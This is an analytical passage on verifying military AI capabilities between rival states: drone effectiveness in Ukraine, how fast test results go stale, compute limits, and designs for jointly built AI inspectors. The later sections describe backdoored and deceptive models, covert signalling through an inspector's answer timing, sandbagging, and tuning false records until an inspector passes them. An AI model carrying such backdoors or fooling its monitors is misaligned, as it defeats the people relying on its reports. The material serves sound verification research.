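Ukraine has produced the most combat experience with small AI-guided weapons, but the published figures are field estimates, not results from controlled trials. In 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operators' skill. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported the same year that drones that could steer themselves without constant radio contact hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for drones without that ability.

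The improvement is plausible because jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone during the final approach, but its size is less certain. The two baselines differ by a factor of two, partly because a drone can reach a target without hitting it. Crews may also save their more expensive AI-guided drones for clear targets in good weather. Isolating the software's contribution would require assigning both kinds of drone at random to similar missions, which armies at war have little reason to do.

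### From 95 per cent recognition to a mission rate

A recognition score measures only one step in a successful attack. Suppose a drone's software identifies the right vehicle in 95 per cent of 400 verified test images. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate for such images is between about 93 and 97 per cent. To destroy a target, the drone must also launch, find the right area, keep working under jamming and detonate its warhead. The other rates below are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

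| Step | Assumed success rate (range) | Success rate so far | Range so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the target | 95% (93–97%) | 95% | 93–97% |
| Launches properly | 90% (85–95%) | 86% | 79–92% |
| Navigates to the area | 80% (70–90%) | 68% | 55–83% |
| Keeps working under jamming | 60% (40–80%) | 41% | 22–66% |
| Arms and detonates | 90% (85–95%) | 37% | 19–63% |

The mission rate is 37 per cent, and the highest plausible value is more than three times the lowest. If the errors in the five rates were independent, they would rarely all fall in the same direction, and a range of about 23 to 50 per cent would be more realistic. But some of the errors would be correlated, because heavy jamming can disrupt both satellite navigation and the radio link.

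In this example, the verified recognition score has little effect on the mission rate. Raising it from 95 to 99 per cent would lift the mission rate by less than two percentage points, while raising survival under jamming from 60 to 80 per cent would lift the mission rate to 49 per cent. But if smoke, camouflage and damaged vehicles cut recognition in the field to 70 per cent, the mission rate would fall to 27 per cent. The test would reveal that weakness only if its images included such conditions, and the prover would have little reason to suggest them.

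The uncertainty also affects how many weapons each side needs. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying a target, an army would have to send five drones at the central estimate, three at the top of the widest range and about 11 at the bottom. A rival that knew the exact recognition score could still be wrong by a factor of more than three about how long the other side's drones would last.

### How armies use their weapons

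Even an accurate mission rate would leave out how commanders combine drones with infantry, artillery and aircraft. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics with which an army fights, matters more than the quality or quantity of its weapons. Since the early twentieth century, he writes, firepower has been so lethal that troops in the open cannot survive for long. Successful armies respond with what he calls the modern system. They spread out, use cover and concealment, move in small groups while other units suppress the enemy's fire, and coordinate different kinds of weapon. In defence, they also hold positions in depth and keep reserves.

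In Biddle's theory, better technology mainly increases the penalty for armies that use their forces badly. In one of his cases, German forces broke through British lines in March 1918 without a large advantage in numbers or technology. In another, the British attacked near Caen in July 1944 with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans and failed to break through. Biddle attributes both results mainly to how the armies fought.

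The 1991 Gulf War is a harder case for him, because many people credited American technology for the victory. Before the war, analysts saw a large Iraqi army with thousands of tanks and eight years' experience of fighting Iran, and many expected thousands of American deaths. About 240 of the coalition's roughly 795,000 troops were killed in action, fewer than one in 3,000. Analysts had overestimated the number of Iraqi soldiers in the area, but that error was too small to explain the result.

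American tanks could see and hit Iraqi tanks at ranges where the Iraqis couldn't respond, and weeks of bombing had weakened Iraq's forces. Biddle accepts that this technology mattered, but argues that it was so effective because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes. Some parked tanks behind piles of loose sand that revealed their positions without stopping a shell, and units failed to post lookouts far enough forward. When analysts reran one tank battle in a computer simulation without those mistakes, American losses rose sharply even though the Americans kept their advanced equipment. This evidence has the usual weakness of a simulation, but unlike the real battle, it separates the effects of skill and technology.

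In February 2022, many Western officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, but it did not. Watling and colleagues later estimated that Russia outnumbered Ukraine by 12 to one north of the capital. But Russian columns stuck to a few roads, often without enough infantry to protect their armour, and many soldiers learned they were going to war only shortly before it began. Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023, which used Western tanks, stalled in minefields and under Russian fire, so better equipment did not produce a breakthrough for either side.

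Both forecasts support Biddle's claim that equipment is a poor guide to results, but they also show why a rival would find his theory hard to use before a war. The theory relies on skill, and analysts could see how badly Iraq and Russia used their forces only after the fighting had started. Both armies had looked more competent beforehand. Biddle was also writing about large land battles, so his argument has little bearing on a cyberattack, which a small team might carry out without an army.

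AI could blur the distinction between weapons and their use. A planning model that coordinated drones and artillery well would supply some of the skill that Iraq's commanders lacked, so a test of that model would measure part of how well an army uses its weapons. Officers would still have to trust the model's plans, and troops would have to be able to carry them out.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews conducted for OpenAI with senior national security figures, many of whom considered military adoption of AI the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that AI's effect on armed forces depended mainly on how they assimilated it. He compared an army that couldn't do so to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". OpenAI sells AI to governments and so has an interest in faster adoption, but Danzig's point is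 also a reason not to rely on its products' test scores. Two armies could buy the same model and gain very different amounts from it, depending on whether they had changed their training, supply and command to suit it.

A rival could learn more from a live trial in which a unit that had trained with the system fought an unfamiliar opponent under jamming, because the trial would test several of the factors that affect performance in war together, including the people.

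## How long a verified result stays true

Even a realistic trial tests only one version of a system on one day, and some armies now change their drone software every few weeks. The result stays true of the model that inspectors tested, because a model's weights don't change on their own. But it becomes a less reliable guide to the capabilities of the force using that model, as the owner improves its systems and the enemy learns to counter them.

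### What can change after a test

Suppose a state proves that its planning model scores 80 per cent on an agreed test and gives its rival a hash of the weights. It can then strengthen its forces in at least six ways, only two of which would change the hash.

| Change after the test | Hash of the weights | Other signs an inspector might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Changes | Heavy chip use for weeks or months |
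| Fine-tuning (brief further training for a narrower task) | Changes | Very few, since a handful of chips may be enough |
| New tools or software around the model | Stays the same | A new hash for that software, if the state committed to it |
| More computing for each answer | Stays the same | More chip time per task |
| New data, such as maps or enemy radio frequencies | Stays the same | Very few, if the model reads the data from a separate file |
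| Wider deployment | Stays the same | More chips, drones or users |

A changed hash shows that the weights changed, but not whether the change mattered. Rounding the weights so that the model fits on a smaller chip produces a completely different hash, even though the model is nearly the same. Better tools or more computing per answer can raise a score sharply, as the tests of Astra showed, without changing the hash. A state could commit to all of its software instead, but then even a correction to a map display would produce a new hash, and inspectors would have to work out which changes were important.

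Russia's Geran attack drone, a version of the Iranian Shahed, shows how much a weapon's capabilities can change while its airframe keeps the original design. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, the early models flew to fixed coordinates and could not communicate. In the summer of 2025, Russia began fitting them with radios that relay signals from drone to drone. Adding a camera let an operator watch live video and choose a new target in flight.

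### Update rates in Ukraine and the United States

Software for small drones probably changes fastest. *How software modifications affects drone warfare the russian example*, by a Swedish master sergeant and from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, describes a Russian group that rewrote the open-source program connecting a drone to its pilot. Ukrainian operators had learned to fake the pilot's signal and stop the motors, so the group removed the ability to stop them in flight. Pilots then couldn't stop them either, and some people were injured. The group released version 5.2 in August 2024 and version 10 almost a year later, with updates monthly or even every two weeks. The author knows of at least 25 such modified programs, about four of which had regular updates in 2025.

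Hardware changes more slowly. The Geran's navigation antenna has several elements, and each extra one lets it resist another source of jamming. CSIS dates an eight-element antenna to January 2025, a 16-element one to March and a new layout of 16 to about three months later. *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in September 2026 that 20-element antennas were due that month. These steps were at least two months apart, although CSIS describes the cycle as one of weeks rather than years. In an article published by CEPA, Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the US think tank CNA, puts the cycle of new drones and new defences at two weeks to three months, a range that covers both speeds.

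Older equipment stays useful in some places longer than in others. For *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe*, Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) interviewed a reconnaissance pilot who still found outdated drones useful on quieter parts of the front, where the enemy did less to stop them.

A result can also go out of date when only the enemy changes. Ukraine was shooting down about 90 per cent of Russia's propeller-driven attack drones. Russia then switched to faster jet-powered ones, launching about 450 in June 2026 and 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data in Outlook India's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine’s Air-Defence Gap*. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) puts Ukraine's interception rate against the jet-powered drones at 50 to 60 per cent early that summer and nearly 80 per cent by December. These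 are one side's wartime figures. If they are roughly right, an observer who had verified the 90 per cent rate in spring would have expected 10 per cent of drones to get through, but 40 to 50 per cent of the new ones did, and anyone still relying on that summer rate in December would have underestimated Ukraine's defences.

The United States wants to update its larger models quickly too. In a memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the renamed defence department, told its AI office to arrange for the latest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Meeting this schedule is to be a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. The memorandum also calls for systems built from replaceable parts and for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". The forces may not meet these targets, but if they did, and a supplier released a new model every three months,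 the model in service would change twice between half-yearly inspections. The department also lists testing and certification rules among the "blockers" to rapid fielding that it wants to eliminate, so it may be reluctant to accept a rival's tests.

### How often nuclear inspectors came

Nuclear inspectors could work at a slower pace than inspectors of military AI would need to. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and required a full exchange of data every six months. Between exchanges, the two sides notified each other of changes to their forces, usually within five days.

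The IAEA bases its timetable on how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into a bomb. It aims to detect a diversion within about a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is nearly ready for use, three months for spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The same principle would suit AI, with inspectors returning before a change could alter the balance between the two states. Counting data centres every six months might be enough, because they take many months to build, but a test of drone software could be out of date in two weeks.

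Many drone updates probably don't alter the balance for long, because the other side responds. In late 2025 Russian armoured vehicles advanced under fog that blinded the daylight cameras on Ukraine's drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to about four by the end of the month. CEPA attributes the fall to the thermal cameras that Ukraine fitted to many of its drones. A rival that wanted to measure Ukraine's general strength, rather than its strength in a particular week, would not have needed to test every new camera.

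### A score that is six months old

Progress in general-purpose models is less likely to cancel out in this way. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a rough idea of how quickly a score becomes outdated. Inspectors might find that a state's best cyber model has a time horizon of eight hours. If the time horizon of the state's best model doubles every four months, after six months it will be about 23 hours, which is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times what the inspectors measured.

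The four-month doubling time is Anthropic's reading of METR's data, from *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. At those rates, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 4.1 or 1.9 in six months, so the eight-hour result could imply 15 to 33 hours by then. After only one month, the range would be about nine to ten hours. Frequent testing therefore reduces the effect of uncertainty about the rate of progress, as well as the age of the result.

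Recent measurements can't show which rate is right. METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. The tasks are also mostly software work, so a doubled time horizon might matter a great deal for a cyberattack but very little for a drone whose main problem is jamming.

### Compute limits that lose their meaning

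Limits on training compute go out of date too. Daley points out that better algorithms can let a permitted training run produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. A state can also give a finished model new abilities by using more computing power per answer, without any further training.

If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, a state would need only an eighth as much after two years. It could then obey a fixed limit on training compute and still gain the ability. Negotiators could cut the limit to an eighth to prevent this, but smaller training runs are easier to hide, and the lower limit would cover many more civilian projects. Estimates of strength based on chip counts also go out of date, because the same 100,000 chips can produce a better model each year. Daley still considers training compute worth monitoring for now, as a source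 of early warning, but not as a permanent measure of what a state's AI can do.

### Gan's response window

A verified gap between two states can become more dangerous even if neither improves its models. Gan imagines a 36-month pause in which two countries stop making their AI more capable but keep installing chips. Inspectors who compared the two countries' models during the pause would find the same gap every time, but the later the follower secretly resumed work, the faster it could close that gap, because it would have more chips. It would need 12 months to catch the stopped leader if it resumed on the first day, 8.61 months if it resumed at month 12, and 5.74 months if it resumed at month 24.

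This catch-up time is the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the secret work and restart its own. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring. A secret advance is worth 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other side discovers it in time, both end up in a race worth 1. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of discovery is at least 32 per cent, because cheating is then worth at most about 2.5 on average (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2). Reaching that chance within 5.74 months takes about twice as much monitoring as reaching it within 12 months.

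Each country pays for the monitoring and gains only 1.5 by avoiding the race, so neither has a reason to continue once monitoring costs more than 1.5. In the example, this happens when the window falls below 6.89 months, so the countries can sustain the agreement until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain it until month 31.8. After that, the pause would end before a cheat could catch up, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start.

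These dates depend on numbers that Gan assumed, including the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and a fixed 12-month window for the follower to respond to a secret advance by the leader. He also assumed that compute doubles every six months. If it doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's research would have the same effect. His monitoring cost leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which would probably shorten the agreement further.

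The direction of the result is more convincing than the dates, because a secret advance takes less and less time as long as the follower keeps adding research capacity. In the model, a pause that stopped both countries from adding chips would keep the window from shrinking.

### Keeping results up to date

With continuous monitoring, a verifier would learn of many changes soon after they happened. Using the chip logs and network taps that Baker and colleagues propose, inspectors could identify the models, data and code in use at a data centre and ask to test a new version when it appeared. Daley wants checks to run during training, because finding a forbidden run after its owner has copied the model would be too late to serve as a warning. The INF Treaty provides a precedent for continuous monitoring. Under it, American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and watched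 its gates all year round. Missiles had to leave the plant through a gate, but a drone can receive new software by radio or from a laptop. The method therefore suits large models in data centres much better than weapons in the field.

States could also declare each change and let inspectors test the new version, much as New START required notifications. Testing every update would overwhelm the inspectors. If a state updated 20 systems every two weeks, it would declare ten new versions a week. Inspectors with time for two tests a week could choose versions at random, so each would have a one-in-five chance of being tested. An important improvement that stayed in later versions would have a 74 per cent chance of being tested at least once within 12 weeks. Random retests would probably work best alongside continuous monitoring, which makes undeclared changes harder to hide. Each declaration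 would still reveal to a rival when the state was repairing something, so a state at war would be unlikely to keep making them.

Agreed update windows would keep each result true for longer. The two states might install and test new versions only at the start of each quarter. But no army under attack would wait up to three months for a fix for jamming, and the American 30-day target would rule out the arrangement for most systems. If urgent repairs were exempt, either side could call any improvement an urgent repair. Update windows may suit software that rarely needs to change, such as the software that carries nuclear launch orders.

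A verifier could instead measure how fast a rival's strength is changing and allow for that rate between tests. Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian drone project, has already called for forecasts of Russian technology six months to a year ahead, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. But past growth can mislead, as it did when the CIA took seven years to notice that Soviet weapons purchases had levelled off. A state could also make its progress look slow by holding back on the second of two tests. Growth in its chip stock is harder to fake, and in Gan's model that growth shortens the response window.

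A state's strength also depends on how quickly it adapts. CSIS argues that advantage increasingly depends on being able to keep changing a weapon after it enters combat. The Department of War already requires monthly reports on how quickly its leading AI projects deliver updates. Rivals could exchange such figures and support them with dated hashes of successive versions, without revealing what any version does. The hashes would show how often a state changed its software, but the state could inflate that number with trivial updates. Inspectors would still need to test some versions to learn whether the changes helped.

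## Whether rivals could trust a jointly built AI inspector

If armies change their software every few weeks, keeping up would take many inspectors, and each would go home knowing some of the host's secrets. An AI inspector might solve both problems by examining a state's secret files, telling the rival only what both states had agreed it could share, and keeping no memory afterwards.

### An inspector that forgets

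Human inspectors can't unlearn what they see, which is a large part of the transparency-security tradeoff. An AI inspector in Britain between the world wars would also have seen the country's low stocks of war material, but the shortage would have stayed secret if the inspector could only answer "yes" or "no" to a question about the number of aircraft. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such an inspector would raise the ceiling on monitoring, because the rival could have nearly complete access through it without learning how to attack more effectively.

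An AI inspector could also help determine whether the state has a better model than the one it presented, which a test score can't show. Training logs, purchase orders and internal reports would probably contain traces of such a model, just as import records did of Iraq's biological weapons. A human team would need years to read all these records, and no government would allow it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors of a private company direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search its records and flag possible violations for further review.

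The general idea comes from privacy research. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) that a capable AI model can act as a go-between for parties that don't trust each other. The model must retain nothing from one task to the next, information must enter and leave only by agreed routes that the parties can check, and the parties need good reason to think the model can do the job. In the paper's example closest to an arms inspection, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely, and the company wants to protect its business secrets. The two sides agree on a model and the exact wording of its instructions. The model reads the company's code and can output only "YES" or "NO".

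Shumailov and colleagues accept that this offers weaker guarantees than cryptography, since nobody can prove that a model will interpret ordinary language correctly. When they asked a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to check solutions to a mathematical puzzle, it was right only 35 per cent of the time. That score no longer matters much, because far stronger models have appeared since, but the researchers also noticed that the model was better at writing a program to check the solutions than at checking them itself. An AI inspector should probably work the same way, leaving counting and comparing to ordinary software, which both sides can read line by line, and using AI only to judge what documents mean.

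Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe what they call the first working system of this kind. They found that running a model inside protected hardware is not enough, because its answers can still reveal what it has read. They therefore trained the model to resist leaking and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers, which lowered performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and the design does not cover attacks that deduce secrets from side effects such as a chip's timing. Hospitals and banks might accept those terms, but the Chinese and American militaries would be unlikely to trust each other's chips with their files.

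### How two rivals might build one

Suppose the United States and China each want to know whether the other has a cyber model that scores above 80 on an agreed test. They would first need a question that two honest readers of the same files would nearly always answer the same way. "Is there a dangerous model here?" is too vague, but "Do these records show any model that scored above 80?" might work.

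Both sides would then contribute training data and examine each other's contributions. Leading models learn from trillions of words, so neither side could read everything. The training program is short enough to read, and each side could compile it independently. The program needs random numbers, for instance to set the starting weights. The two states could each choose a secret number, exchange hashes of the numbers, and then reveal the numbers for the program to combine. Neither could steer the result, because each would have to fix its number before seeing the other's.

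Each state would next train the model on its own chips and compare the hash of the finished weights. Matching hashes would show that both had followed the same recipe. But computers round after almost every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different weights and a completely different hash. Engineers can enforce a fixed order on identical chips, though this slows training. Enforcing the same order would be much harder if the American copy ran on Nvidia chips and the Chinese copy on Huawei's.

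The inspector would run in a closed room on the prover's territory, since the prover wouldn't let its files leave. Hashes made when the records were created, along with the network taps described earlier, would help show that the files were genuine and not prepared for the visit. Shumailov and colleagues imagine building the model into a chip, which the parties could X-ray and compare with its blueprints. A shielded enclosure would block radio signals, and the chip's memory would clear when the power went off.

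The inspector might be allowed to answer only "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and only at a fixed time. If it could answer at any second within an hour, its choice of second could convey almost 12 bits of information. Even with fixed timing, a rigged inspector would need only 36 yes-or-no answers to give the position of any building on Earth to within a 100-metre square.

To retire the inspector, the two sides could fill its memory with random data and ask for samples back, which would show that no space was left for anything else. They could then destroy the drives. The verifier would prefer to take the whole machine home and check whether the prover had tampered with it, but the prover couldn't allow that, because the machine had held its secrets.

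### Thirty years of information barriers

Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with information barriers, which show only a red or green light. The host has to know that nothing else gets out (certification), and the inspector has to know that the light reflects a real measurement (authentication). A device supplied by the host could have a hidden switch that turns the light green for an empty box, while one supplied by the inspector could secretly record the warhead's design.

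One answer is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. To be sure that a rigged device is used on the warhead, the host would have to rig them all, including the one the inspector dismantles. This works only if the inspector can recognize tampering, which is very hard with modern chips.

Britain and Norway began working on such problems in 2007. The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative was meant partly to let a state with nuclear weapons and one without them explore verification together without spreading weapons secrets. According to a UK government account, the two teams negotiated the scope of an inspection and toured the facilities in December 2008, then carried out a full inspection of the dismantlement of a single imaginary warhead in June 2009. Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the inspecting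 state. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) reported on the exercise and on a parallel project to develop an information barrier.

The exercises involved friendly governments and no real warhead, so they could reveal faulty procedures but not how rivals would behave. Even so, Reistad and Elbahtimy's *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* concludes that the need to protect secrets is likely to make complete confidence impossible, or at best very difficult. The study was a joint project of King's College London and British and Norwegian institutions.

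The United States and Britain ran a similar exercise in 2010 and 2011, as the imaginary countries of Tachonia and Avalonia. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the two sides negotiated which instruments to use and how, before Tachonian inspectors came to verify the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the exercise showed how easily participants could lose confidence in the process. If close allies could lose confidence during a role-play, rivals would probably lose it faster when inspecting real weapons.

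The closest precedent for a device built by rivals is an information barrier that Russian scientists developed with American help and demonstrated in the closed city of Sarov in 2009. No inspector has used it under a treaty. Kütt and Glaser (2019) write in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that almost 30 years of research had produced several prototypes but none that was widely accepted, because it is so hard to show that a device has no hidden switches.

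Kütt and Glaser's solution was a prototype built around the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple II home computer. It has only about 4,200 transistors, and they are large enough to examine under a microscope. Its designers also had no idea that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to sabotage it for that purpose.

An AI inspector could not run on such a chip. An Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion transistors, roughly 19 million times as many, and a large model needs many H100s. A vintage processor could still control which messages leave the room, since checking that a message is one of three permitted answers and releasing it on the hour takes very little computing. This would help the host far more than the verifier, who would still have to trust the chips that produced the answer.

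### Backdoors that no examiner can find

Even if the chips were perfect, the model could contain a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger that only the attacker knows. An inspector with a backdoor might work correctly in every trial, then report "no violation" whenever a file contained a certain phrase. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, the researcher Carl Shulman said that governments would currently find it very difficult to rule out backdoors in a model from another country. He said that large software products already pose the same problem, because no security agency can find every flaw in a program as big as Windows.

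*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, if standard cryptography is secure, whoever trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can plant a backdoor that no practical test will detect. For some kinds of model, the buyer can't find the backdoor even by reading every weight. This is true even if the buyer prescribes the data and the training program, and the attacker controls only the random numbers. The proofs for fully visible weights cover fairly simple models, not the large language models that would read a ministry's files, but they show that two states cannot rely on examining the finished weights.

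Experiments with language models suggest that joint access to the weights and training data would help rivals a great deal in detecting hidden behavior, but would not come close to guaranteeing that they found it. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors deliberately planted in models. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The examiners in the British sandbagging exercise did worse, although they knew what kind of problem to look for.

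### A shared room with separate inspectors

In the hardest case that Goldwasser and colleagues studied, the attacker controls only the random numbers, and drawing them jointly would remove that control. Matching training runs would show that nobody had altered the weights afterwards. But if one side had slipped harmful examples into the shared data, both runs would learn from them and the hashes would still match. When the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, suggested retraining from shared data, Shulman called him a bit too optimistic, because people have managed to hide vulnerabilities even in software that anyone can read. He still thought that a full record of how a model was made would give a cheat more chances to make a mistake.

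It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on this by Goldwasser and three other researchers. Their guarantees apply when the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, but judgements about a laboratory's paperwork don't follow one.

Both states would have a copy of a jointly built inspector, so a state that wanted to cheat could also test false records on its own copy until it found a set that passed. Better training can't fix this weakness, and building the inspector more openly makes it worse. Shumailov and colleagues raise a similar concern about open models, which attackers can study offline.

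Rivals would therefore probably do better to build the room together and the inspectors separately. Cankaya's plan for monitoring data centres works this way, with each side bringing its own computers into the closed room. AI agents in the room can make judgements too complex for simple programs, such as whether a record shows a forbidden use. If China kept its inspector's weights secret, American officials couldn't practise deceiving it. They also wouldn't need to trust the inspector, provided they controlled what left the room.

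The plan also includes a way to use powerful chips that nobody fully trusts. A small, simple device gives the chips a calculation to repeat but withholds the result the prover claimed, so sabotaged chips can't fake a match. This works because a repeated calculation has one right result. It is less useful for judging documents, since two honest inspectors may disagree.

Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on what a first version of the detector should look like. They want it to work between great powers that trust none of each other's chips. He describes the field as tiny and says that almost nobody in mainland China works on verifying AI treaties. For now, American researchers would have few Chinese counterparts to design the detector with.

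The states would also need a rule for combining the inspectors' answers. If an alarm counts only when both inspectors raise it, the prover can program its own inspector never to raise one. If one inspector's alarm is enough, the verifier can have its own raise an alarm whenever it wants a closer look at a site. Shulman mentions majority voting as a possible defence against backdoors. But if each state controls one inspector, a third inspector would decide every disputed case, and the states would again need a third party they both trusted.

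Shulman has a more promising suggestion for a state that is behind in AI. It could use its own AI to cross-examine the stronger state's model, under rules that make lies hard to sustain. This could work because checking an argument is often easier than finding one. Researchers could test the rules beforehand by training a strong model to lie and seeing whether it can fool a weaker judge. Shulman cites early work in which Redwood Research, a US research group, had GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors and tried to obtain correct code without letting any backdoors through. The researchers made some progress but did not catch every backdoor.

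### One real alarm in three

Even an AI inspector that neither state has rigged will make mistakes, and a larger share of its alarms will be false when violations are rare. Suppose one site in 100 breaks a rule, and the inspector detects 95 per cent of violations but also raises an alarm at 2 per cent of compliant sites. In 10,000 inspections, it will catch 95 of the 100 violations and raise 198 false alarms at the other 9,900 sites, so only about one in three of its 293 alarms will be real. If one site in 1,000 broke the rule, fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real.

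Every alarm would also expose some of the host's secrets, because human experts would probably have to investigate and would see what the AI inspector was supposed to keep from them. A state with 50 compliant sites, each inspected once a year, could expect one false alarm a year.

A second inspector would help if the two made different mistakes. The table applies the same rates to 10,000 inspections by honest inspectors. The third row assumes that when one inspector raises a false alarm, the other also raises it half the time.

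| Rule for raising an alarm | Violations caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Both must agree, with independent errors | 90 | 4 | 96% |
| Both must agree, with half of false alarms shared | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Either is enough, with independent errors | almost 100 | 392 | 20% |

Two AI inspectors are likely to share errors, because AI models learn from much of the same public text and an ambiguous document could mislead both. Building them separately would reduce the overlap, which is another reason to prefer separate inspectors to a joint one.

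A clean result seems more reassuring, because with one inspector only five of the 9,707 sites that pass are in violation. That figure assumes that real violations are no better hidden than the mock ones each side would plant in trials to measure the 95 per cent detection rate. A state with a working backdoor could pass every time.

### Who would settle a dispute

If the inspector raises an alarm and the inspected state denies a violation, someone has to decide who is right. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines who carried out inspections under past arms control agreements, using an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two parties, 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95 per cent) relied on the parties' own inspectors. In agreements with more members, 53 per cent did, while 26 per cent relied on bodies created by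 the treaty and 21 per cent on existing outside organizations.

If the United States and China followed the American-Soviet pattern, they would inspect each other without a neutral judge. American and Soviet negotiators left disputes to joint commissions in which neither side could outvote the other. Such a commission can clear up a misunderstanding, but a state determined to deny a violation can keep denying it. An AI inspector might make denial easier, because the accused state could blame the software.

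Institutions have a larger role when one state accuses another. They carry out nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, but account for only about a fifth of all mechanisms. This sample is small, and the data cover what states agreed to, not which inspectors were better at finding violations.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use the same database to argue that a treaty with many members would need a new inspectorate. They would model it on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose roughly 100 inspectors enforce the chemical weapons ban, because states find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. They also want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, since states seldom demand an inspection of a violator backed by a great power. No state would then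 have to make an accusation, but at the error rates in the example, two out of three automatic inspections would go to sites that had done nothing wrong.

An inspectorate would also struggle to hire people who could build or check an AI inspector. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Without such engineers, the inspectorate would have to get its AI inspector from a company, and the companies with the most capable models are nearly all American or Chinese.
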